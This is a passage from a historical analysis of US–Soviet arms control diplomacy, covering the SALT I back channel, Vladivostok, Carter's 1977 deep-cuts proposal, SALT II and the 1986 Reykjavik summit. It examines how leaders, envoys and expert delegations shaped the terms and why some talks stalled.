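Smith learned about the channel on 19 May, the day before the announcement. He noticed almost at once that the freeze seemed to apply only to land-based missiles, although the Soviet Union was also building missile submarines quickly. In a note that Krepon quotes, Smith recorded "how loose the drafting was" and wrote that he had told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for it.

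In January Kissinger had told Dobrynin only that the United States would make a proposal on submarine missiles later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the missiles in the agreement, so by the spring of 1972 Kissinger had to get them back in. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) reproduces part of a conversation from 31 March, less than two months before the summit. Nixon asked whether they actually wanted the submarine missiles included. Kissinger said he thought they did not, but he could not see how to go against the Chiefs.

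In April Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow to save the agreement. The terms from these exchanges allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines if it scrapped older launchers as the new boats entered service. Submarines were now limited, but the limit was high, and the Americans had asked for it late, with a summit date already fixed.

On 25 May, the night before the signing, the two sides still disagreed about whether to count about 20 old Soviet diesel submarines carrying 60 short-range missiles. Kissinger consulted Smith, who was still in Helsinki with the delegation. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to the Moscow talks to give firm advice. As a fallback, he suggested leaving the old boats outside the freeze if the Soviet Union put no modern missiles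 on them and counted any replacements. He then cabled again to urge a harder line, because he thought the Americans needed a replacement formula they could explain without admitting to "a free ride for the Soviets".

Kissinger was furious. He asked how 60 missiles with a range of 300 to 700 miles, on submarines that had to surface to fire, could be a free ride when they were less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force. In return, Moscow would accept a ceiling on its submarine missiles and lose 240 older launchers. Kissinger was probably right on the military question. But this was a poor way to settle a treaty text, because the chief negotiator was in another country, advising on exchanges he had not seen.

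### Did the channel help?

Nixon and Kissinger argued that they had negotiated well from a weak position, and that the normal process could not have produced these agreements. Their argument has some merit. Their government was divided between officials who wanted to ban both ABMs and MIRVs and officials who wanted to keep MIRVs and at least four missile defence sites, and someone kept leaking the American position to newspapers. In December 1970 Moscow was offering an agreement on missile defences alone, but by May 1971 it had publicly accepted that limits on offensive weapons would come with it.

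In *Détente or Razryadka?*, Stackhouse (2013) uses the telephone transcripts from 1969 to 1977 to argue that Kissinger and Dobrynin built up enough empathy and trust to get past their countries' ideological differences. The May 1971 calls partly support him, since the two men patched up a quarrel that could have ended the channel. But trust also allowed Kissinger to accept an unwritten assurance where he had wanted a word in the text.

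Smith thought the breakthrough was smaller than claimed. In his memoir he wrote that the Soviets had insisted on linking offence and defence from the start and had only partly moved away from this in late 1970. If so, Kissinger had brought the Soviets back to an earlier position. Semenov's conversations with Smith suggest that the delegations might have reached the same trade themselves, although Semenov may have raised it only because Kissinger already had.

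The announcement also put Nixon's leverage at risk before the delegations had secured the other half of the bargain. When Kissinger told Laird about it on 19 May, Laird warned that the prospect of an agreement would make it harder to persuade Congress to fund Safeguard. Nixon believed his leverage depended on Moscow expecting Safeguard to go ahead.

Krepon calls the negotiations a train wreck that produced historic agreements. He thinks the secrecy did not improve the terms and contributed to a backlash in Washington within two years. Smith described the process as random and the leaders' participation as erratic. The private channel probably brought the agreement in principle forward, perhaps by some months, but did little to shorten the work on terms. Most of the damage seems to have come from hiding the channel from Smith. Kissinger could have talked privately to Dobrynin and still asked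 his own delegation in January whether the freeze should include submarines.

### Why the limits counted launchers

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the Soviet Union at up to 1,618 land-based missile launchers and the United States at 1,054, and allowed the Soviets more submarines. It did not limit warheads. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, explains the unequal numbers as compensation for American advantages in warheads, accuracy and MIRVs.

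The negotiators counted launchers because each side could check them from space. A missile silo is large and stays where it is, and a submarine spends months in an open shipyard before it sails. A satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Somebody would have to go and look, and as late as 1977 President Jimmy Carter said that the Soviet Union had never agreed to the principle of on-site inspection. (A limit on AI training would raise a similar problem, since chips are easier to count than the work people do with them.)

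A launcher count could greatly understate the threat from missiles with multiple warheads. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of America's 1,054 silos would need 2,108 single-warhead missiles, more than the Soviet Union had in silos, but only 211 missiles with ten warheads each. According to the Defense Department history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. By 1977 the Soviet Union had 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles. If each held an SS-18 with ten warheads, they would count as 308 under a launcher limit but deliver 3,080 warheads.

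MIRVs also gave each side a stronger reason to strike first, because one attacking missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. The launcher ceiling may have encouraged MIRVs, because a country that could not build more launchers could still add warheads to those it had, and the 1972 agreement allowed it to modernise its launchers.

Smith's supporters blamed the closed White House process for failing to restrain MIRVs. Smith had wanted to stop MIRVs early, and at a committee meeting in April 1970 he argued that the president should decide whether to control weapons technology at all. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, asked why the United States should negotiate away its technological lead. This was nine months before Kissinger made his offer to Dobrynin, and Krepon writes that neither Washington nor Moscow would accept Smith's approach. An open process would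 probably have failed to restrain MIRVs too. Kissinger does deserve some criticism for telling Nixon in July 1970 that limits on Soviet defences would increase the pressure to curtail American MIRVs, a forecast that Krepon notes proved entirely wrong.

One partial remedy was to set a second, lower ceiling for launchers of missiles with MIRVs. But a silo holding a missile with one warhead can look the same from above as a silo holding a missile with six. The negotiators eventually agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, because flight tests are easier to observe than warheads. This rule overstates the number of MIRVs a country has deployed, which is why Moscow treated accepting it as a major concession.

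### Vladivostok: two numbers and two gaps

The Interim Agreement was due to expire in October 1977, and the Americans wanted equal totals in its replacement. In the autumn of 1972, an interagency committee chaired by Kissinger had compared three possible ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers: about 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level), and 1,500, which would have meant large cuts for both. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate.

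After becoming president in August 1974, Gerald Ford agreed to meet Brezhnev if preliminary talks could develop the basis for an agreement, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. They met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November and settled on 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be launchers with MIRVs. Each country could choose its own mix. The joint statement of 24 November left out the numbers and referred only to "a certain agreed aggregate number" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974). Under the statement, the delegations would resume negotiations in Geneva in January, and talks on possible reductions would start by 1980–81. The Gerald R. Ford Foundation's *Salt II Discussions with USSR* quotes Ford's belief that he would sign a treaty as soon as technicians had resolved a few remaining problems.

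This was a better-prepared bargain than Kissinger's in 1971, and it settled a question the delegations had found hard. Brezhnev gave up the larger total his country had under the 1972 agreement. Ford accepted a ceiling above what the United States had and got no limit on throw weight. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had argued that equal numbers would not protect American missiles while Soviet missiles could carry so much more weight. When the two countries signed SALT II in 1979, they kept 2,400 as the initial ceiling and 1,320 as the ceiling on launchers with MIRVs, although they counted some bombers toward the second figure.

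Two weapons did not fit the formula. The Americans were developing the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies to its target under its own power. The Soviets had a new bomber that NATO called the Backfire. The Soviet Union said it was medium-range, but American officials worried that it could reach the United States, for instance by refuelling in flight.

The dispute over cruise missiles was about the wording of a memorandum. On 10 December 1974 the two governments recorded the Vladivostok terms, including a limit on air-to-ground missiles. Kissinger maintained that this meant only ballistic missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who had been in the room, said that the two sides had made no exception for cruise missiles. Carter later gave what may be the fairest explanation, that people did not understand the weapon well in 1974 and the leaders never discussed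 it in detail. A specialist reading the draft might have prevented the dispute by asking whether "missile" included cruise missiles.

The negotiators also could not finish everything else while they argued about these weapons. In July 1975 Gromyko told Kissinger that Moscow would accept the rule about types of missile only if the two sides also agreed on cruise missiles. The gap in the leaders' text on cruise missiles therefore held up a rule that the Americans needed to check compliance with the leaders' second number. In Helsinki that summer, Brezhnev complained to Ford about the Backfire and asked who was giving Ford false information about it. Kissinger went back to Moscow in January 1976 for more talks on both weapons. Ford left office a year later without a treaty.

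### Carter's comprehensive proposal

Carter at first hoped that an early treaty would prepare the way for deep cuts, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), but within weeks he decided to try for substantial cuts immediately. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron* (1986) that he and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, were the main people pushing for this.

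Secretary of State Cyrus Vance delivered Carter's proposal to Brezhnev in Moscow in March 1977. The table compares it with what Ford and Brezhnev had agreed and with the treaty that followed.

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| Launchers with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200, or 1,320 including bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
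| Land-based launchers with MIRVs | No separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Heaviest Soviet missiles | No cut | 150 | No cut from 308 |
| Cruise missiles | Disputed | None above 2,500 km; none above 600 km on aircraft other than heavy bombers | Limits on bombers that carry them; temporary 600 km limit on land and at sea |
| Backfire | Disputed | Not counted, if the Soviet Union accepted restrictions | Not counted, with separate Soviet assurances |

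Carter also wanted to ban new and mobile land-based missiles and to limit each side to six test flights a year of land-based missiles and six of submarine missiles. If Brezhnev refused the package, Vance's fallback was to sign the Vladivostok numbers and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later.

The White House had warning that neither version would be acceptable. In his 15 March *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1977) objected to leaving out cruise missiles because the two sides had already worked out several formulas for them. He was willing to discuss cuts as soon as they had signed the agreement, and said that some could take effect before it expired in 1985, provided that the two sides settled cruise missiles first.

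On 21 March Vance described both versions to Dobrynin, stressing that the numbers were not final. *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (Dobrynin, 1977) records that Dobrynin told Vance neither was a real basis for agreement, and that the comprehensive one looked even worse than the fallback. When Dobrynin asked what the Soviet Union would get in return, Vance answered mainly that the United States would give up the M-X, a large mobile missile it had not yet built. Vance still had a week before going to Moscow, and he told Dobrynin that the National Security Council would probably meet twice more. But the proposal he took to Moscow was much the same, with a total that could go as low as 1,800.

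Vance handed over the texts on 28 March. According to the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977), Gromyko had opened by asking whether every new American government would throw its predecessor's agreements "into the bin". Gromyko promised an official reply later. Vance wrote in his memoir, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, that he had expected objections to particular numbers and perhaps a counterproposal. On the evening of 30 March, Brezhnev rejected everything, called the American position one-sided and harmful to Soviet security, and offered nothing in its place.

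In 1971 Kissinger had worked out his terms with the Soviet ambassador and hidden them from his own government. Carter instead won his own government's support for terms that the Soviets had told him they would not accept. He told reporters on 30 March that his officials had prepared the package over five or six weeks and that the State Department, the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and key members of Congress all thought it fair (Carter, 1977, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*).

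### Why did Brezhnev refuse?

The terms themselves are a large part of the answer. Vance told Dobrynin that the United States had about 2,150 launchers and bombers. Two years later Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300 to get down to 2,250, so it had around 2,550. If the totals were similar in 1977, a ceiling of 2,000 would have required the United States to remove 150 and the Soviet Union 550. A ceiling of 1,800 would have required them to remove 350 and 750. On these totals, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 400 more than the United States under either ceiling, although Carter claimed that deep cuts would affect both sides about equally.

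The rest of the package also favored the United States. It would have halved the heaviest Soviet missiles, a class the United States did not have, and capped land-based missiles with MIRVs at roughly the number of Minuteman IIIs the United States had already deployed. Vance could reasonably reply that the lower ceiling on MIRVs as a whole would affect the United States more, because it was ahead, and that the M-X would eventually have threatened Soviet silos. But Moscow would have scrapped missiles it had already paid for in exchange for an American promise not to build new ones.

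Carter's decision to reopen the Vladivostok agreement also helps explain the refusal, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the terms. Brezhnev also rejected the fallback, which kept the Vladivostok numbers, so deep cuts cannot have been his only objection. Carter described the fallback as ratifying what the two sides had agreed, but in Moscow's view it dropped an important part of that agreement, the limits on cruise missiles. However, Brezhnev later signed a treaty that went below the Vladivostok figure of 2,400, so he was not defending the number for its own sake.

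Reopening the deal also revived demands that Moscow had set aside. The Soviet Union had long wanted to count American aircraft that could strike its territory with nuclear weapons from Europe or from carriers. Gromyko told Vance that Moscow now reserved the right to reconsider such questions, and wondered aloud whether it had conceded too much. Vance answered that the Americans would then have to raise the issue of Soviet medium-range missiles. Moscow could tolerate a ceiling of 2,400 that left out the American aircraft, but they would matter more under a ceiling of 1,800.

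Publicity is a weaker explanation for Brezhnev's refusal. Carter had called for deep reductions in a speech at the United Nations on 17 March, which may have irritated Brezhnev and made the trip look like a public relations exercise. But Carter did not set out the package in detail until 4.50 p.m. on 30 March in Washington, almost 1 a.m. in Moscow, after Brezhnev had already refused. Publicity probably did more harm afterwards. Carter had told congressional leaders he would "hang tough", and he told reporters he would not offer proposals piecemeal, because the Soviet Union tended to take the parts it liked and go on negotiating the others. Gromyko responded with his own press conference the next day.

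Human rights disputes had soured relations. In February Carter wrote to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, and Brezhnev complained that the president was corresponding with a renegade. On 30 March reporters asked Carter whether this had caused the talks to fail. He said he had no evidence that it had, though he could not be certain, and noted that Brezhnev had raised human rights in a different meeting from the one on SALT. During Vance's visit to Moscow, the two governments also agreed on shipping and embassy sites and set up eight groups to study other subjects, including a complete ban on nuclear tests. If Brezhnev had meant to punish Carter over Sakharov, he would probably have refused more than he did. Brezhnev's and Dobrynin's private objections before the trip were also specific and mostly about weapons, and they closely match what Gromyko told Vance in Moscow.

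### The three-part treaty

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva in May and agreed on a three-part framework that set different time frames for different issues. A treaty lasting until 1985 would build on the Vladivostok numbers. A protocol lasting about three years would limit the weapons they could not agree about, including mobile missiles and land- and sea-based cruise missiles. This let both sides postpone a permanent decision on cruise missiles. A statement of principles would commit them to seek deeper cuts in the next round. Moscow got its treaty based on Vladivostok, and Carter got a lower ceiling and a promise to discuss the rest of what he wanted.

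The detailed work took another two years. Gromyko visited Washington in September 1977. The near-final draft that Time described ran to 62 pages, and its ceiling of 2,250 was so far above Carter's original figure that the Pentagon could have added weapons under it. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The Arms Control Association's *President Carter’s Admirable Arms Control Legacy* recounts that the treaty met heavy criticism in the United States and that Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

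Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Carter had let go of the bird in his hand to chase the bird of his dreams. That is a little unfair, because nobody had a finished treaty to ratify in March 1977. Disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire had already delayed an agreement under Ford for two years, and Brezhnev would not sign without settling them. The two governments agreed on a new formula less than two months after the Moscow meeting, so the direct delay was short. But Soviet officials no longer trusted Carter to keep to what Ford had agreed, and it is much harder to say how much that prolonged the later bargaining.

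## What did the package at Reykjavik achieve, and why did the meeting end without a deal?

In January 1985 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and Gromyko, who was still Soviet foreign minister, agreed in Geneva to hold three sets of arms control talks at once: on strategic weapons, on intermediate-range weapons, and on defence and space. The Soviet Union had walked out of the previous talks in late 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Europe, and it wanted limits on SDI in return for coming back. The ministers agreed that their delegations would consider and resolve all these questions "in their interrelationship". Moscow took this to mean that it would not have to cut its missiles unless the United States limited missile defence. The Americans thought each set of talks could finish independently of the others.

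Reagan and Gorbachev loosened the link when they first met, in Geneva that November. Their joint statement called for early progress where the two sides had common ground, such as on a 50 per cent cut in nuclear arms and an interim INF agreement. An INF agreement could now go ahead without a settlement on space weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev again made an INF agreement depend on such a settlement. This was re-linking, which means tying together issues that the parties had agreed to treat separately.

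### The abolition plan of January 1986

Much of what Gorbachev offered in Iceland came from the plan he had announced in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Marshal Akhromeyev had started work on it in the spring of 1985. He took the idea to Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, and to General Nikolai Chervov, who ran the General Staff's legal and treaty department. He had a few military experts draft the plan, and hardly anyone else knew about it until the end of 1985.

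The plan had three stages. The two countries would first halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all five countries would give up short-range nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. From 1995, they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan also required a ban on space weapons and strict observance of the ABM Treaty.

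Its drafters put the chances of American acceptance close to zero, but thought the offer would strengthen Moscow's negotiating position and make good propaganda, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would still have its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev was more hopeful, because Reagan had often said that he wanted a world without nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also made it hard for his generals to oppose deep cuts later by adopting a plan they had written.

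Reagan's first reaction was to ask why they should wait until 2000. His advisers disagreed about how to reply. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought Gorbachev was trying to kill SDI, and he wanted to offer nothing new, while Shultz wanted to answer with an American plan. Shultz wrote in his memoir that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, opposed even holding a National Security Council discussion, because the president would then order his officials to draw up a programme for abolition. In his letter of 22 February, Reagan endorsed the goal of abolition but made a new offer only on INF. His negotiators in Geneva had instructions to refuse any talks on the later stages as premature. The American government had therefore done little to work out how abolition would happen by the time the two leaders discussed it in October.

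### How each side prepared

On 15 September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest "a quick one-on-one meeting", perhaps in Iceland or London. They met 26 days later.

The Americans went to Iceland expecting to prepare for a later summit in the United States. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains their briefing papers. On 2 October Shultz wrote to Reagan about the meeting without forecasting any agreement. The best result expected in Shultz's own briefing book was a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads between the American proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet proposal of 6,400. On 4 October Sestanovich, one of Reagan's Soviet specialists, predicted that Gorbachev would be coy about a future summit and that Reagan would have to press him to reveal his intentions.

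That same day Gorbachev told the officials preparing his position that he wanted something with "breakthrough potential". He asked them to take account of American interests and to put strategic weapons first, ahead of nuclear testing. Several Soviet drafts survive, and according to Hoover Press's commentary, one still begins with testing and space. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, disliked an early draft and helped change the order. At a Politburo meeting on 8 October, Gorbachev ruled out intermediate positions. He was ready to make concessions to get his full programme, and he accepted that the meeting might fail.

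Gorbachev had brought a package to Reykjavik, but the Americans had prepared for a conversation. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador who had dealt with Kissinger and Vance, had warned Reagan on a farewell visit to the White House in April that without "a clearcut minimum goal" the leaders would be going into a summit blindfolded.

### Gorbachev's offer

The leaders met at Hofdi House, a small building by the sea, at 10.40 on the morning of Saturday 11 October. Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko, joined them 50 minutes later. Gorbachev presented four linked offers:

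- The two countries would halve their strategic weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that worried the Americans most. Moscow would stop counting American aircraft based near Soviet territory, the demand that Gromyko had threatened to revive in 1977.
- They would remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and Moscow would leave British and French forces out of the count. They would freeze shorter-range missiles and start talks on those and on Soviet missiles in Asia.
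- Neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. During that time they would confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories.
- They would open negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests.

The first two offers moved substantially towards American positions. Shultz later wrote that Gorbachev "was laying gifts at our feet". Over lunch, Nitze called Gorbachev's package the best Soviet proposal in 25 years. Perle was warier and pointed out that the Soviets could move missiles from Europe to Asia and bring them back whenever they liked.

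Reagan read out a prepared reply that afternoon, within hours of receiving the package. He would accept a ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers, a Soviet figure, and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,500 of them on ballistic missiles. He also tried to separate strategic weapons from the rest of the package. According to the U.S. State Department's memorandum of the session, he asked that an agreement on them "not be held hostage to progress in other areas".

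The exchange that followed shows how easily leaders can go wrong over numbers. Reagan had said 6,000, but the interpreter said 7,500. Gorbachev recognised 7,500 from an earlier discussion of a 30 per cent cut and asked whether Reagan still wanted 50 per cent. Shultz had to correct the figure. Gorbachev then handed over a sheet of data on both arsenals and proposed to halve every category, which he thought would end years of argument about sublimits (lower ceilings on particular weapons within an overall limit). Reagan said he did not know all the figures and wanted experts to look at the idea. But he did see the main problem, that the Soviet Union would still have more than the United States if both cut by half. He also noticed that the sheet listed over 500 American bombers when only a little over 200 were in working order.

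Gorbachev replied that this was not a matter for the experts. He complained that Viktor Karpov and Max Kampelman, who led the two delegations in Geneva, would only keep serving the same porridge. But he agreed to let a group of experts meet at eight that evening and have their work ready for the leaders in the morning.

### What the experts did overnight

Nitze led the American group. In an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny recalled being surprised by the Soviet group, which was almost entirely new to the Americans apart from Karpov. Its leader was Akhromeyev, the Soviet Union's most senior officer, who had started the abolition plan and was now negotiating its first stage.

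The negotiators made no progress for the first several hours. According to the Soviet transcript, the University of Maryland's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986, Record of Conversations* (1986), Akhromeyev kept to Gorbachev's idea of halving each type of weapon. When Kampelman asked what this meant in numbers, Akhromeyev answered that the United States would go from about 1,020 land-based missiles to 510, and the Soviet Union from 1,398 to half that, 699. Nitze refused to discuss unequal levels. Karpov objected that the American figures did not amount to a 50 per cent cut. The United States had roughly 2,200 launchers and bombers, so a ceiling of 1,600 would cut only about 27 per cent.

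After a break to consult his leadership, Akhromeyev proposed instead that the two sides cut by 50 per cent to an equal number of launchers and an equal number of warheads. This removed the main American objection. The negotiators soon agreed on about 1,600 launchers and bombers and no more than 6,000 warheads for each side, and Akhromeyev accepted that the Soviet Union would give up a significant number of its heavy missiles.

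Savranskaya and Blanton criticise Nitze's team for practically ignoring the new Soviet offer and negotiating from older American proposals. Akhromeyev made much the same complaint that night. But the offer would have given the Soviet Union a higher ceiling on land-based missiles, and the Soviet side dropped that part before morning. The package was supposed to bypass the experts, but it still needed their negotiation to become acceptable.

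They also agreed, more or less, on how to count bombers. The Americans did not want to count bombs and short-range missiles, because a bomber has to get past air defences to use them, and the Soviet Union had far more air defences. Akhromeyev would not leave bombers carrying only these weapons out of the warhead total altogether, but he proposed to count each one as one launcher and one warhead. A hundred such bombers, each with 16 weapons, would add 100 to the total instead of 1,600. Long-range cruise missiles would count separately. Nitze first said he was not ready for this, then said "Fine", provided the text made it clear. Akhromeyev answered that they were not writing a treaty that night and could put it in later.

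Rowny, who had fewer reservations, told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the rule was entirely satisfactory and followed ideas he had discussed in September with Chervov and the diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh. He said he had also tried these ideas out on Karpov in Moscow on his way home. The ceilings also predated the meeting, since 1,600 had been a Soviet proposal and Nitze's team had brought 6,000 from Geneva. The experts therefore spent the night choosing among options that they and their colleagues had been discussing for months, and they could do so quickly because Akhromeyev had the authority to choose.

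The two sides spent hours on sea-launched cruise missiles. They agreed to limit them separately from the total of 6,000, but Perle explained that ships fired nuclear and conventional versions from identical launchers, so an inspector could not tell which was which without looking at the missile. Nitze wanted to write that the sides would "strive to find" a solution. Akhromeyev said this was a wish, not a commitment, and insisted on writing that they would find one. Nitze eventually agreed to promise "a mutually acceptable resolution", although nobody knew what it would be.

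The group agreed in principle that verification should include exchanges of data, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspections of the remaining missiles. It could not agree on Soviet missiles in Asia, the purpose of talks about nuclear testing, or anything to do with missile defence, so these issues went to the leaders. Kampelman said the laboratory limit was unacceptable. Akhromeyev said there would be no cuts in strategic weapons without stricter observance of the ABM Treaty. He ended by saying that the group's work had "not led to great results".

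### From halving to abolition

The experts had worked for ten hours, about as long as Reagan and Gorbachev spent together over the weekend. On Sunday morning both leaders said they were disappointed, although Reagan thought they could be proud of the agreement on strategic weapons.

They then settled the INF question that the experts had left them. Neither side would have intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could keep 100 warheads in Asia, where Nitze put its current force at 500 to 600, and the United States could have 100 on its own territory. Leaders are well placed to make this kind of decision. The experts already understood the alternatives, and someone with enough authority only had to choose a number.

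The discussion of nuclear testing went worse. Both sides accepted that talks would begin with verification of two existing treaties and lead eventually to an end to testing. But Gorbachev wanted to call them talks on banning tests, while Reagan wanted to call them talks on testing. According to the U.S. State Department's memorandum of that morning, the two leaders spent a good part of their time drafting a single paragraph. Reagan offered to move the sentence about the final goal to the top of the paragraph. Gorbachev said that this would not help and suggested leaving the wording to Shultz and Shevardnadze.

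That morning, Shultz also asked whether Gorbachev's ten-year pledge on the ABM Treaty matched the time he thought it would take to eliminate ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said it did. Reagan had already proposed in July to eliminate these missiles while moving to shared defences, and that idea now seemed to fit the Soviet timetable. Perle and Robert Linhard, an air force colonel on the National Security Council staff, drafted a new and much larger offer on the spot.

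By late afternoon there were two texts. Both committed the two countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their strategic weapons in the first five. In the second five years, the Soviet text would abolish all remaining strategic weapons, while the American one would abolish only ballistic missiles. The difference was important because a world with bombers but no missiles would have suited the United States. Akhromeyev had told Nitze during the night that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than 350 bombers.

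Reagan and Gorbachev settled this difference in a few sentences by going further than either of the two very ambitious texts. Reagan asked which weapons Gorbachev had in mind and suggested getting rid of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said, "We can do it." They had not worked out what would happen to British, French and Chinese weapons, or how anyone would check that the last few warheads were gone.

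The promise of abolition did not settle the dispute over SDI. Both leaders wanted abolition, so neither could offer it in exchange for a concession on missile defence. It may even have made concessions harder, because Gorbachev could argue that the United States would not need a shield once the missiles were gone, while Reagan could argue that the Soviet Union would then have no reason to object to one.

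### The break over laboratories

The final session began at 5.30 on Sunday afternoon. Reagan presented what he called the last option he could offer. Under it, both countries would continue "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty", according to the Soviet notes in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Gorbachev noticed that the proposal no longer included the word "laboratories".

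The American wording left the two governments free to keep disagreeing about what the treaty permitted. During the night Nitze had argued that the treaty did not clearly forbid tests of new kinds of defence in space. Karpov had answered that the statement Nitze relied on applied only to fixed defences on the ground. Gorbachev wanted a rule that would hold whichever reading was right, but Reagan thought Gorbachev's proposal would kill SDI. Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up the programme, and offered to share the technology. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories.

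Reagan finally asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and that people in Moscow would call him a fool. They left at 6.50. In the Soviet notes, though not the American ones, Reagan tells Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway".

Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had been at Reykjavik, later told Nitze that the laboratory limit had been the main obstacle. The limit was badly defined. The Soviet proposal would have banned tests of space-based components in space, except for research and testing in laboratories, but it left unclear whether tests on outdoor ground ranges were allowed. When Kampelman pressed him overnight, Akhromeyev said that everything outside a laboratory was forbidden. Nitze understood Shevardnadze to mean the same. Yet on 30 October, 18 days after the summit, the Politburo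 was discussing a position that would allow tests in the air and on ground ranges but not in space. According to the U.S. State Department's memorandum of his talk with Nitze, Velikhov suggested setting numerical thresholds below which research would be unrestricted, with lasers as one example.

Better preparation might therefore have narrowed the gap before the leaders met, but it probably would not have closed it. The revised Soviet position would still have banned tests in space, and when Shevardnadze raised the subject in Vienna in November, Shultz refused to discuss what the treaty allowed. The two sides also disagreed about what would happen after ten years. The American text would have let either country deploy defences, while Akhromeyev said only that they would have to find a mutually acceptable solution. For that weekend at least, SDI was a blocking issue, meaning that neither side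 would accept terms the other could accept.

Gorbachev had weakened the case for insisting that SDI be confined to the laboratory. On Saturday he told Reagan that SDI did not concern the Soviet Union militarily, because the Soviets would respond in a different way. His difficulty was explaining to his people and allies why they should disarm while the ABM Treaty was falling apart. Akhromeyev told the Americans that he feared an endless arms race as much as the military danger. Neither concern obviously required such a strict limit.

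The two governments described the break differently afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reported Shultz as saying that Gorbachev had tried to amend the ABM Treaty to restrict SDI to the laboratory. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* noted that Gorbachev and Karpov had publicly denied asking the United States to give up the programme. Both accounts were roughly accurate. Gorbachev's proposed limit would have allowed research to continue, but only in a form that Reagan believed would achieve nothing.

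### What the meeting settled and what the package cost

| Issue | Experts agreed overnight | Leaders agreed on 12 October | Still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms | 1,600 launchers and bombers; 6,000 warheads; a rule for counting bombers | To halve them in five years, if the rest of the package held | Sublimits; how to verify sea-launched cruise missiles |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Outline of verification | None in Europe; 100 warheads each elsewhere; a freeze on shorter-range missiles | Detailed inspections; cuts in shorter-range missiles |
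| ABM Treaty and SDI | Nothing | No withdrawal for ten years | Tests outside laboratories; deployment after ten years |
| Nuclear testing | Nothing | Nothing | Name and purpose of the talks |
| Abolition | Not discussed in detail | Spoken agreement on the goal, dependent on SDI | Nearly everything |

None of this was binding. Gorbachev had made the whole package depend on the ABM Treaty, so when the leaders could not agree on that part, they could not sign even an outline on INF, although they no longer disagreed about its main numbers. As in the earlier example with three issues, a proposal that would have passed alone failed because it was tied to one that would not.

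A reasonable defence of the package is that it may have produced Gorbachev's concessions, even though it then prevented either side from using them. He dropped his demands on British and French weapons and offered deep cuts in heavy missiles because he hoped to get limits on SDI in return. If Reagan had invited him to discuss INF alone, he might have offered less.

The concessions survived because people had written them down. By 22 October Washington had sent its Geneva delegation new guidance on defence and space, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) included the texts the two sides had exchanged in Iceland. In its instructions on strategic arms, now in the Reagan Library, Washington used the limits of 6,000 and 1,600 and told the delegation to keep asking for the sublimits Akhromeyev had refused. The INF and START treaties later drew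 on these terms.

Gorbachev was pleased with the result. On the flight home he said he was even more of an optimist after Reykjavik and now understood that Reagan was not completely free to decide. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook", but that the summit had been a breakthrough. Shultz seemed gloomy at his press briefing that Sunday, though a one-page State Department paper, apparently written the same day, was very positive about the summit.

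### The people who had not been asked

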